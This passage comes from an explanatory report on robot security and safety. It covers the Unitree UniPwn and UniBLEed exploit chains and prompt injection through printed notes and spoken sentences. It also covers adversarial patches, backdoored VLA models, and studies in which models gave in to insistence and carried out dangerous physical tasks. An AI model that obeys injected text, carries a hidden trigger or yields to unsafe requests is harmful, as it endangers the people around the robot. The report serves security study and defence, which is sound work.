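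Makris and another researcher, Kevin Finisterre, found a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. They made the flaw, called UniPwn, public on 20 September 2025, and IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how it worked. The robots all encrypted their setup messages with the same built-in keys, which Makris had posted online in July. Anyone with the keys could pass as an authorised user.

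An intruder could run commands on the robot with root access, not just change its Wi-Fi settings, because the software that handled those settings could mistake part of a message for a command. The flaw affected both robot dogs and humanoids because their firmware comes from the same original code, according to a Spanish government record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

Makris and Finisterre called the flaw wormable, meaning that one compromised robot could compromise others without human help. An attack required a Bluetooth radio, the shared keys and a program that sent the right messages. A compromised robot already had the radio, and the attacker could install the keys and the program on it. The robot could then search for other Unitree robots nearby and repeat the attack on each.

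However, the worm was a prediction, though a well-supported one. The researchers' published attack only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum reported no test in which one robot infected another.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025, and they say the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. It gave no firmware version that owners could use to check whether their robots had the fixes.

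### UniBLEed and the limits of the two-robot test

By the following summer, the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the standard G1 humanoid, no longer relied on a shared key alone. It gave a nearby device an encrypted package containing key material for that robot, which only Unitree's servers could decrypt. This looks like an attempt to fix the weakness behind UniPwn, though Unitree may have had other reasons.

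Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who spent about three months on the robot, found that the new arrangement had moved the problem to the cloud. Unitree's server would open the package for anyone logged in to a free account, without checking whether the account owned the robot (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). DJI had made the same mistake at a different point. Someone standing near a stranger's G1 EDU could therefore get the robot's key from Unitree.

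The key didn't give Laflamme full control, so he used it to make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled, and then exploited a flaw in how the robot's Bluetooth software handled memory. That gave him root access to the computer that runs the motors, cameras and speaker. A second flaw gave root access to anyone who could reach the robot's internal network, because a service for the robot's chatbot accepted files without proper checks. Laflamme also used the second flaw to gather information that made the Bluetooth attack work.

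Laflamme published his findings on 27 August 2026. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, with firmware versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The official record, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), classifies the Bluetooth flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. That is correct for the robot, which accepted the first message from anybody, but the server's failure was in authorisation. Both checks had to fail for the attack to work as Laflamme demonstrated it.

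*Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, rates the severity at 7.7 out of 10 and the complexity of the attack as high. Laflamme needed a chain of flaws, and a failure at any point would have stopped him. But the complexity mostly stops protecting people once somebody writes a program that carries out the whole chain, because others can then run it without understanding the attack.

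Laflamme also called his attack wormable. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) explains that a compromised G1 can pass the attack to the next one in range, "and so on indefinitely". His test involved only two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The test is still an advance on UniPwn because it shows that one robot can attack another automatically, but it doesn't show how reliably the attack would work through walls or on a third and fourth robot.

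How far such a worm could spread depends mostly on how close together the robots are. If one flat in 100 had a vulnerable humanoid and Bluetooth reached 20 other flats, each compromised robot would infect 0.2 others on average. An outbreak would then total only 1.25 robots, including the first (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on). But in a warehouse with 30 of the robots in range of one another, the first could infect all 29 others directly. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a Bluetooth worm would probably be more dangerous today in a storeroom, repair centre or laboratory than in a block of flats. They also ignore the fact that people move robots around, and a robot infected in a storeroom could later go to somebody's home.

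### Is the G1 EDU fixed?

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. He says this blocks the exact attack he demonstrated. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. The change also makes it much harder for the worm to spread, because a compromised robot can no longer get a neighbouring robot's key from the server.

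Reports differ on whether firmware fixes are available, mostly because they date from different weeks. On 28 August, The Hacker News found no confirmed release that fixed either flaw. On 2 September, Хакер wrote that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but hadn't said whether customers could get them. Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* says that the company had already released first updates, but doesn't name a version.

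Modern Robotics & A.I. published the latest and most specific account in December. In it, Laflamme says that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he hasn't tested it. This fits the earlier reports fairly well, since The Hacker News wrote before the release and Хакер only a day after it. So a fix probably exists, but nobody independent is known to have confirmed that it works.

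Unitree handled this report far better than the 2025 report on UniPwn, when it ignored the researchers. Paganini writes that Laflamme called the cooperation close to ideal and received $5,000 in rewards, while Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700.

An update may not fix a robot that has already been compromised. Makris warned in 2025 that an intruder could install a hidden program that starts with the robot and blocks new firmware without the owner knowing. Attackers might also forge an update. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that outsiders can work out how Unitree encrypts its firmware, so an altered update could pass as genuine. The entry appears to cover everything Unitree was selling in February 2026. It also says there was then no publicly documented way to get a false update onto a robot without its owner's knowledge,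 so the weakness was not a complete attack, though attackers might build on it.

It is also unclear how many other robots are affected. Laflamme's title refers to any Unitree G1, but his tests and the official records cover the G1 EDU. The Hacker News notes that Unitree sells the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the new flaws in other Unitree robots.

### Other people on the robot's network

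As the flaw in the chatbot service shows, designers often treat a robot's own network as safe. The Vision 60, a robot dog that the American company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams, is an extreme example. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could watch through the cameras and steer it without a login. Using another flaw, an attacker could cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control. INCIBE, the Spanish agency that published the warning, listed no fix.

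The Vision 60 isn't a household robot, and household robots may not share its flaws. But a home network has more strangers on it than a military one is supposed to. Guests, lodgers, carers and former partners may know the Wi-Fi password, and so may anyone who obtained it from a Shark vacuum before July. If a robot accepts commands from everyone on the network, anyone with the Wi-Fi password can control it.

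### The data that Unitree robots send out

A robot may already be sending its data somewhere, so an attacker who wants that data doesn't always have to break in. In September 2025 Alias Robotics published an analysis of the G1. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* describes the same setup flaw and shared key as in UniPwn. The analysis also covered telemetry, the data that a machine reports about itself. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente* (Piacente, 2026) reports that the G1 sent information about its state to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator.

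Unitree disputes part of this. *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (Pandaily, 2025) summarises a statement in which the company says its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only after the user agrees. Unitree says that connected robots send basic data, such as serial numbers and the robot's condition, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region, and that it doesn't collect private data without consent.

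The two sides agree that connected robots report on their condition, but disagree about whether users know and where the data goes. Some headlines overstate the claim that the robots send sound and pictures to China. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum only that the data could include sound, pictures and spatial data. An independent laboratory could settle much of this by decoding everything a G1 with current firmware sends over several weeks, first with the internet permission off and then with it on.

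Telemetry alone doesn't give anyone control of the robot's arms. As this report uses the term, telemetry makes a robot "compromised" only if the recipient has no right to the data, which depends on what the owner agreed to. But the robot does keep a connection open to a server, and the DJI and Shark cases show what a stranger can do if that server has poor permission controls. No published test shows anyone taking over a G1 through its telemetry connection.

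Unitree has had trouble with this kind of connection before. Pandaily reports that Unitree blamed an incident with its Go1 robot dog on hackers who illegally obtained the keys to another company's remote-access service and used them to alter data and take control. Makris, who found the Go1 flaw, calls it a back door. He told IEEE Spectrum that such flaws are either deliberate or the result of sloppy development, and that "both answers are equally bad". That is nearly right for an owner, since a stranger can use either kind of flaw just as easily. But whether the flaw was deliberate still matters when deciding whether to trust the company's next update.

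### What a count of robot flaws can tell us

Individual cases can't show how common such flaws are, but the flaw database that VicOne helped to build gives some indication. The Robotic Hacking Community launched it on 2 December 2026, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first results, based on data up to 16 November.

Of 1,134 records that the group assessed, including those on drones and AI software, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that someone could exploit over a network or from nearby. Only eight required touching the hardware. The remaining 229 probably required existing access to the machine's software, a common category in vulnerability scoring. Of 255 flaws in robots alone, an attacker could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing the owner to do anything. Only about half had a confirmed fix, and the compilers judged that nearly a third could seriously affect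 physical safety.

The figures are shares of published flaws, not of robots, so they don't show that two-thirds of robots are open to strangers. One record may cover a few hundred robots, and another a million vacuums. The UniPwn record covers four models, while UniBLEed produced two records for one model.

Researchers also choose what to examine. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. A company that sells expensive robots to a few customers may have no reported flaws because nobody outside has ever opened one. Rewards also give researchers good reason to look for flaws that work from a distance, which probably raises the share of remote flaws in any database. Laflamme, for example, got $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the one over the internal network. The Shark attack also began with opening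 a vacuum with a screwdriver, but a catalogue would reasonably count it as remote because the victims' vacuums were elsewhere.

Flaws in a maker's cloud may also never get a catalogue entry, especially if the maker disputes the need for one, as SharkNinja reportedly did. The team that tested the Hookii mower didn't apply for entries. A database built from public records can therefore miss some of the flaws that affect the most homes.

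The low figure for fixes may partly reflect how fixes are recorded. "No confirmed evidence of a fix" covers makers that did nothing, makers that repaired a server without telling anyone, and cases like firmware 1.5.5.0, where a fix probably exists but hasn't been independently confirmed. The figure for AI software is much higher, but many AI projects develop their code in public, where anyone can see a fix. Robots need tested firmware and owners who install it, so some of the gap is surely real, but the published percentages can't show how much.

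The figure for physical danger depends most on the compilers' judgement, and they have a stake in the subject. Researchers from VicOne's laboratory organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to its description on CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the community "vendor-neutral", but VicOne sells security for robots. This doesn't make the records wrong, and anyone can compare them with the original reports, but it is a reason for somebody else to repeat the safety ratings without seeing the first set.

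Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) presented an earlier collection of robot vulnerabilities in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*. Most of them also worked for a company that sells robot security. A change in the number of entries since then would not show whether robots have become safer unless somebody also recorded how many robots researchers had examined and how long they had spent on each.

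## Can a robot's AI be tricked into harmful behaviour without a break-in?

Most of the takeovers described so far relied on a missing check in ordinary software, such as a server that didn't verify who owned a robot. But if a robot runs on a language model or a VLA, anyone who can change what it sees or hears may be able to change what it does, without a password or a network connection.

### Why the model mixes up instructions and surroundings

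A conventional program keeps commands and data apart. When an app sends a vacuum the instruction to clean the bedroom, "clean" is the command and "bedroom" is data. The name of a room can't become a command unless a programmer has made a mistake, such as the one UniPwn exploited.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the maker's rules, the owner's request and a description of the room as one sequence, and calculates its answer from all of them. Makers can mark where the owner's request begins and train the model to give it priority. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in other text, but it doesn't block them every time, as a proper permission check would.

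Printed words reach the model through the robot's camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes how a notice on a counter or a label on an appliance enters the system as an observation and leaves the owner's instruction unchanged. If the model follows the text, this is prompt injection, and software that looks for altered commands will not detect it. Researchers have misled smart-home assistants in a similar way with text in a calendar.

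A VLA mixes the picture and the instruction even more thoroughly, so even a pattern without words can affect the arm.

Designers can't solve this by making a robot ignore all text around it. A care robot may have to read the label on a medicine bottle, and it should take account of a wet-floor sign. The difficulty is letting the model use such text as information without obeying it.

### Printed notes in the camera's view

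In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested how printed notes affect AI planning in a sorting task. They photographed a table with a robot arm, three coloured baskets, and plastic fruit and vegetables. Each photograph included one of 20 misleading notes or, for comparison, a friendly greeting. Three vision-language models (VLMs), which take in pictures and text and answer in text, had to plan which item the arm should pick up and where to put it.

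The researchers ran 5,670 trials. The misleading notes produced the result an attacker would want in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, while the greeting never did. An attacker would only have to get a piece of paper in front of the camera, although the researchers made this easy by always putting it in the same prominent place. No robot arm moved during the trials, so the percentages show how often the models made bad plans rather than how often accidents happened.

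Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked. Notes that cited an operator, a control system or a safety rule as their authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the wording of the owner's command. Both models were most vulnerable when the command stated the whole sorting rule. The researchers suggest this is because the note then has an explicit rule to overwrite.

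In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation of its plan mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. Qwen, however, rejected roughly four in five of the notes it mentioned, a better record than either of the other models. It mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks on it, or about 345 trials, and complied in only 90. These figures, which are Samarakoon and colleagues' own, contradict their argument that Qwen did better only because it paid less attention to text in pictures, and that it always complied when it did mention a note.

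Covering all text before the model received the picture stopped every attack, but the researchers acknowledge that this could also stop a robot from reading medicine labels. Warning the model to ignore text in the scene stopped nearly all attacks on Gemini and Qwen but only about three-quarters of those on GPT-4o.

Signs can also mislead moving machines. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for misleading wordings, then tested them on AI systems for drones and self-driving cars and on a real robotic vehicle. The Decoder reports that the signs worked in more than 87% of the physical tests with the vehicle, and that they still worked when the lighting and viewing angle changed. This attack takes more preparation than writing a note, because the attacker has to try many wordings first. These tests are better evidence about the physical world than tests on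 still photographs, but none of the machines was a household robot.

iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes an on-stage demonstration at a security conference in Taiwan in 2026 by VicOne, the security company that helped to build the robot flaw database. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to trace a heart with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman, and to take up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. When they held a flyer with large, bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog punched instead.

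This is a vendor's claim, and the test was weak. VicOne had trained the model itself, including the fighting response. The article doesn't give the number of trials or mention a test using a flyer without the combat words, which would have shown whether the words mattered or whether covering the picture was enough. VicOne also promotes robot prompt injection as a physical danger through a hacking contest it runs in a simulator.

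### A spoken sentence and full control of a humanoid

An attack on a robot's AI can also let the attacker break into the robot's computer. In December 2025 the security researchers Qu, Xu and Xiao demonstrated this on Unitree robots at the 39th Chaos Communication Congress (39C3), a hacker conference in Hamburg. Unitree's G1 humanoid uses ChatGPT's language model to interpret speech and turn it into actions, according to heise's *39C3* (2025). The researchers report in *Skynet Starter Kit* that a single spoken or typed sentence made the G1's AI run commands on the robot's computer with root access. They say that combining this with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

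The attack worked only because the assistant followed an instruction it should have refused and the software around it ran its output as commands with full control of the computer. The second mistake caused most of the harm. If the assistant could only have chosen from a fixed list of movements, the same sentence might have made the robot wave at the wrong moment, but it couldn't have opened the camera feed to a stranger.

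The finding comes from a talk with demonstrations, so there is no success rate to compare with those for printed notes. It concerns the assistant that Unitree supplies with its robot, while most other experiments use models that researchers set up themselves. The talk also covered flaws in the G1's radio links. heise reports a response from Unitree about one of those flaws but none about the assistant, so it is unclear whether Unitree has fixed the assistant.

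heise also describes a G1 that punched a dummy after hearing a code word. It would be easy to assume that the researchers had talked the assistant into this, but they had altered the robot's firmware to produce the punches.

An attacker who uses speech may not need to be in the room, since a robot can pick up speech from a television or a phone on loudspeaker. Surve and colleagues cite research on voice commands that people can't hear. They also found few tested defences for the part of a robot that interacts with people.

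### Patterns that change the movement

A VLA receives a picture as a large grid of numbers. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate how changing each number would affect the robot's next movement, and use the results to design a printed pattern that pushes the movement off course. This pattern, called an adversarial patch, may look like a colourful sticker to a person.

How well an adversarial patch works depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. White-box access means having the complete model, and grey-box access means knowing part of how it works. With black-box access, the attacker can't look inside the model, so they often design the patch on a different one and hope it also works on the target.

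*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested an adversarial patch on a real robot, with 50 trials with the patch and 50 without for each of two tasks. The patch reduced the robot's success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. The method needs partial (grey-box) access to the model and doesn't work on fully black-box models.

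*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports higher success rates against OpenVLA, a published VLA, in LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms. With white-box access, the patch made the robot fail every time. With black-box access, the robot failed 79.3% of the time with a physical patch and 86.0% with a simulated one. However, it also failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. The black-box attack therefore raised the failure rate by about 40 to 47 percentage points compared with a harmless patch.

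The same researchers also demonstrated their patch on a real Franka arm, a common laboratory robot. When they put the printed patch in front of the camera, the arm moved to a position they had chosen and stayed there until they took the patch away, then resumed its task.

Having several cameras partly protects a robot. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an object designed to confuse the model reduced task success by 14.3% to 18.6% when only one camera could see it, and by 31.2% to 39.9% when three could. The wrist cameras were the most sensitive, probably because the model relies on them to guide the hand.

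In most of this work, an attack succeeds if the robot fails at its task, for example by missing a bottle or dropping it. Causing any failure is much easier than making the robot's arm do a particular wrong thing. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a more selective attack, in which a reusable patch disrupts the handling of whichever object the attacker places it beside, but reports that attacks under practical physical conditions remain challenging. A patch beside a medicine bottle could keep a robot from bringing the medicine while the robot handled everything else normally.

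### Backdoors in a downloaded model

Someone can also build a hidden response into a VLA before the robot reaches the customer. They might slip examples into the training data that pair a certain object or phrase with the wrong movement, or publish an altered model for others to download. The robot then works normally until the trigger appears. Unlike the back door in Unitree's Go1, this one is part of what the model has learned, so reading the robot's code won't reveal it.

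*AttackVLA* (2025) reports 200 trials of this kind of attack on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-fast, a vision-language-action model (VLA). The most effective backdoor made the arm carry out a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, such as putting fried chicken in the rubbish bin, in 50% of attempts. Another backdoor worked in only 20%. Without the trigger, the model with the most effective backdoor still completed 60% of its normal tasks. That is poor for a product, but a user could mistake the robot for an ordinary one that isn't very good yet.

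Everyday objects can trigger a backdoor. The backdoors in *BadVLA* (2025), tested in the LIBERO simulator, responded to objects such as a mug or a red stick and sent the arm on detours that could make it fail its task. But a mug is a poor choice for an attacker because nearly every kitchen contains one, so the robot would go wrong constantly and the maker would investigate. A rare object or a secret code word, like the one in the experiment that DeGeurin described, is less likely to give the backdoor away, but somebody has to bring it into the home.

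A backdoor requires the most access of the three methods, because the attacker has to reach the training data or the model. It could also affect the most homes. VicOne's chief executive told iThome that robot makers widely use open-source models. If that is right, a maker could download one altered model and ship it to customers in a whole fleet of robots.

### Dangerous requests with no attacker

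An attacker hardly needs to trick a robot that will do something dangerous when asked. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent AI models five dangerous tasks. One was openly violent (stabbing a doll), but the other four sounded like chores, such as putting a can on a burner when it held compressed air, or pouring together two liquids labelled as ammonia and bleach.

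When the researchers asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models controlled the gripper of a simulated robot, they refused 19% of the time. Six of them then controlled a real two-armed robot and refused in 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

The model often misidentified the object. In other cases it identified the object correctly but didn't work out what would happen. Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials with the ammonia and bleach, and in 18 of them it still tried to pour. A robot that doesn't refuse may still be too clumsy to complete the task, for example if it drops the can before reaching the burner, but that protection will disappear as robots improve.

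*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examines requests that are harmless in themselves but dangerous because of something in the scene. In one, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Alt tested six models in 11,480 runs, including harmless versions for comparison. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of the hazardous runs when they only had to say what a robot should do, but carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm, and in 52% for the household tasks alone. In 73% of all the unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead.

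The increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% throughout, but when controlling a robot they also left 20% to 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished. Problems with the simulator may explain part of this, because 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks across all models followed a failed movement.

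Claude Fable 5.2 was instead vulnerable to insistence. When controlling a robot, it took the dangerous action at the first request in only 2 of 220 runs, but did so in 54 more after the user insisted. Most models that gave in did so after a simple reassurance that contained no new information. In a home, a seven-year-old could give that reassurance, so overrides of this kind also need authentication and authorisation.

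The two studies reached conflicting results for the leading closed models, which only their makers can inspect. Sun and colleagues found that every model refused less often when it controlled a robot, while Alt found no measurable increase in unsafe actions among the closed models. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra. Alt's models chose from a list of named skills, including speaking to the user, whereas in most of Sun's robot tests the models set positions for the gripper or joints. That may explain part of the difference in results, but Sun's models also rarely refused (25%) when they wrote programs from ready-made skills. Testing the same scenes in both set-ups would help to explain the conflict.

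*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a care robot in a simulated patient room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an alarm or giving a patient someone else's medicine. On average, 54.4% of the responses violated medical ethics. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight ones, and extra training on medical material made no significant difference overall. The test covered only the models' plans. The researchers also switched off extended reasoning in nearly all the models, which may have made some of them look worse than they would be in a product.

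These rates can't be compared directly with those for notes and patches, because the tasks and models differ. But they suggest that an intruder who can give a robot ordinary tasks may not need to fool its AI. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people got robots run by language models to take harmful actions.

### How far simulator results carry over to homes

Models' decisions about whether to obey seem to carry over well from a simulator to a real robot. Sun and colleagues measured almost identical refusal rates in the two settings for gripper control. The rates differed more when the models set joint angles, at 31% in simulation and 41% on the real robot.

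Patches and backdoors lose more of their effect on real robots. *AttackVLA* reports that every attack tested on a Franka arm did worse there than in simulation. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) partly explains this by noting that a real robot smooths out its movements and its mechanics can absorb some bad decisions. Even without access to the robot's model, the patch in that paper still made a real robot fail every time, but it was tested on only three tasks, three times each. A patch may also work less well at home, where the robot moves around, the light changes and objects can block the patch from view.

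Those conditions should affect printed words less, because a sentence means the same in poor light as long as the camera can read it. In the test in *When Prompts Control Robots*, the researchers inserted the text directly into the model's observations, so no camera had to read it. They describe their success rates as an upper limit for that reason.

An average success rate is also a poor guide to whether a particular note would work in a particular home. In the experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, one note worked every time on Gemini with two of the three commands and never on the other two models. An attacker who knows which model a robot uses could test notes on it beforehand and bring only one that works. Without that knowledge, the attacker might choose a note that fails every time the robot passes it.

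*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that safety tests for AI-controlled robots are still mostly run in household simulators, with few realistic settings. Most robots now in homes are vacuums, and a vacuum that doesn't process written text can't follow instructions in a note. The risk is greater for humanoids such as NEO, but none of these experiments tested NEO or took place in an occupied home.

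## Could a compromised robot injure someone despite its safety systems?

How badly a compromised robot could hurt someone depends first on its weight, its speed and how far it can fall. A moving object has a kinetic energy of ½mv², where m is its mass and v is its speed. A falling object gains kinetic energy of mgh, where h is the height it falls and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Energy is measured in joules (J), and one joule is roughly what a 100-gram apple gains by falling one metre.

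The table uses the published masses of NEO (30 kg) and Yarbo's mower (about 90 kg), and a typical mass of 4 kg for a vacuum. The speeds and the height are assumptions.

| Movement | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum driving at 0.3 m/s | ½ × 4 × 0.3² | 0.18 J |
| Mower driving at 0.5 m/s | ½ × 90 × 0.5² | 11 J |
| Humanoid walking at 1 m/s | ½ × 30 × 1² | 15 J |
| Humanoid toppling, its centre of mass dropping 0.75 m | 30 × 9.8 × 0.75 | 220 J |

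The humanoid has about 15 times as much energy when it topples as when it walks. An intruder could therefore injure someone by making it lose its balance nearby, without making it run or swing its arms. If NEO fell like a stiff pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s.

Even with its tiny kinetic energy, the vacuum can injure someone by tripping them, because the energy of the impact comes mostly from their fall. If a 60 kg woman trips over it and her centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 J, more than 2,500 times the vacuum's kinetic energy.

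### Robot energies and the limits for factory robots

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for factory robots that work beside people, sets a maximum force for each part of the body. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces its values. The specification treats flesh as a spring. A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores energy F²/(2k), the formula used to calculate the last column below. A newton (N) is about the weight of the same apple.

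| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Energy at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 0.03 J |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 150 N/mm | 0.06 J |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.13 J |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 0.14 J |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 0.39 J |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 35 N/mm | 0.63 J |

These limits apply to sustained pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification generally allows at least twice the force, and so four times the energy. Even with these higher limits, a walking humanoid has far more energy than the specification allows any of these body parts to absorb.

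However, only part of that energy goes into the person, because someone who is free to move gets pushed back. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the amount in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. When the flesh is most compressed, the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, and the kinetic energy they have lost is in the flesh. This energy equals ½μv², where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) combines the mass of the robot with the mass of the body part involved in the collision. Setting it equal to the energy in the spring gives a peak force of v√(μk).

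For a blow to the chest, the specification uses 40 kg as the mass of the person's body involved. On that basis, a 30 kg humanoid walking into someone's chest at 1 m/s would produce a peak force of about 650 N, compared with a limit of 280 N for a brief contact. This estimate treats the whole robot as one rigid body. Counting only half its mass, as the specification does for robot arms, still gives about 520 N. Soft padding would reduce the force further. A walking collision would therefore probably hurt, but the limits mark the start of pain, so exceeding them doesn't mean that bones break.

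A person lying in bed or standing against a wall can't move back, so the calculated force rises to about 870 N. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the stricter limit of 140 N, meant for sustained pressure, in that situation. The humanoid would have to approach at no more than 0.16 m/s to stay within that limit.

It isn't always clear which limit applies. The paper *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), named after the specification it examines, shows that the specification defines sustained contact in two ways. A robot pressing into someone's belly can meet one definition but not the other.

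A 4 kg robot vacuum that bumps into a standing adult's lower leg at 0.3 m/s produces about 140 N of force, well under the 260 N allowed for brief contact. If it drives into the face of someone who has fallen and can't get up, the force is about 120 N, almost twice the limit for sustained pressure on the face. A sprung bumper would soften both collisions, but the second case shows why even the smallest robots can't be considered harmless in a home where people fall.

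### Limits for healthy adults, applied to frail people and children

The force limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots, includes the specification's limits unchanged. According to the specification itself, they are based on limited data.

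Using pain as the limit is sensible for factory workers. A healthy adult normally feels pain before being injured, so a robot that causes no pain probably causes no damage either. Zanella and colleagues make this argument and note that there is very little good data on mild injuries, because most injury research relies on corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

The argument is weaker for people who need care. Thin skin can tear and brittle bones can break under loads that wouldn't injure a younger person. Someone with nerve damage may not feel the pressure, and someone with dementia may feel it but not move away or call for help. Finding the right limit for an 85-year-old would take measurements on older people that are hard to make ethically.

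The calculation also ignores the risk of a fall, which makes it misleading for children. Suppose the humanoid walks into a child who weighs 15 kg. If the child's chest were as stiff as an adult's, the peak force would be about 500 N, less than for the adult, because a light body gives way more easily. Under the adult force limit, the formula would therefore allow the robot to approach a child faster than an adult. But at the moment of peak force, the child would be moving backwards at 0.67 m/s, compared with 0.43 m/s for the adult, and would be more likely to fall.

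In 2016 a Knightscope K5, a security robot weighing 300 pounds (136 kg), knocked over a 16-month-old in a Californian shopping centre and kept moving, according to *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018). The child was not seriously injured. Nobody had hacked the K5, and it is far heavier than most home robots, but the case shows that a robot can fail to detect that it has hit someone.

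### Knives, heat, stairs and dropped loads

A robot can also injure someone while staying within every force limit. Zanella and colleagues note that the tabulated forces assume a contact area of no more than about one square centimetre, and that a tool or sharp object can reduce that area. A push of 10 N, about the weight of a litre of water, through a knife point of one square millimetre produces a pressure of 1,000 N per square centimetre. They associate pressures above that with a needle and pressures below 50 N per square centimetre with a foam ball. A humanoid that can shake hands safely could therefore still injure someone with a kitchen knife if an attacker controlled it.

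Driving slowly offers little protection from a robot mower, because a separate motor powers its blades. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a security researcher who contributed to the study of the Hookii mower, reports that a debugging service on that machine gave root access without a login. Sensors normally stop the blades when the mower tips over or someone lifts it. Whether an intruder with root access could run the blades anyway depends on how the maker wired those sensors, and IOActive reports no test of this.

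A robot could scald someone without applying any force to them. It could tip a pan of boiling water over them just by opening its hand or turning its wrist, movements it makes all day.

Falls add energy that the motors don't have to provide. A vacuum that drives off the top of a 2.5 m staircase releases about 100 J on the way down, and a 30 kg humanoid about 740 J. Vacuums normally use downward-facing sensors to avoid such falls, but if the onboard computer controls how the vacuum responds to the sensors, someone with root access could make it ignore them. A 5 kg casserole dish that a robot drops from one metre lands on someone's foot with about 50 J.

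The HOBOT window cleaner is the clearest case among products that researchers have tested, because suction holds it on the glass. A 1.5 kg machine that falls 10 m hits the pavement with about 150 J of energy. A safety rope would prevent that if the owner had attached it.

The Hypershell exoskeleton raises a different problem because its wearer can't step away from it. IOActive counts 177 commands that the exoskeleton's open Bluetooth link accepts, including some for the motors, but describes no test on a person wearing the device. It is therefore unknown how far such a command could move the wearer's leg or upset their balance.

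### The allegations about Figure's humanoids

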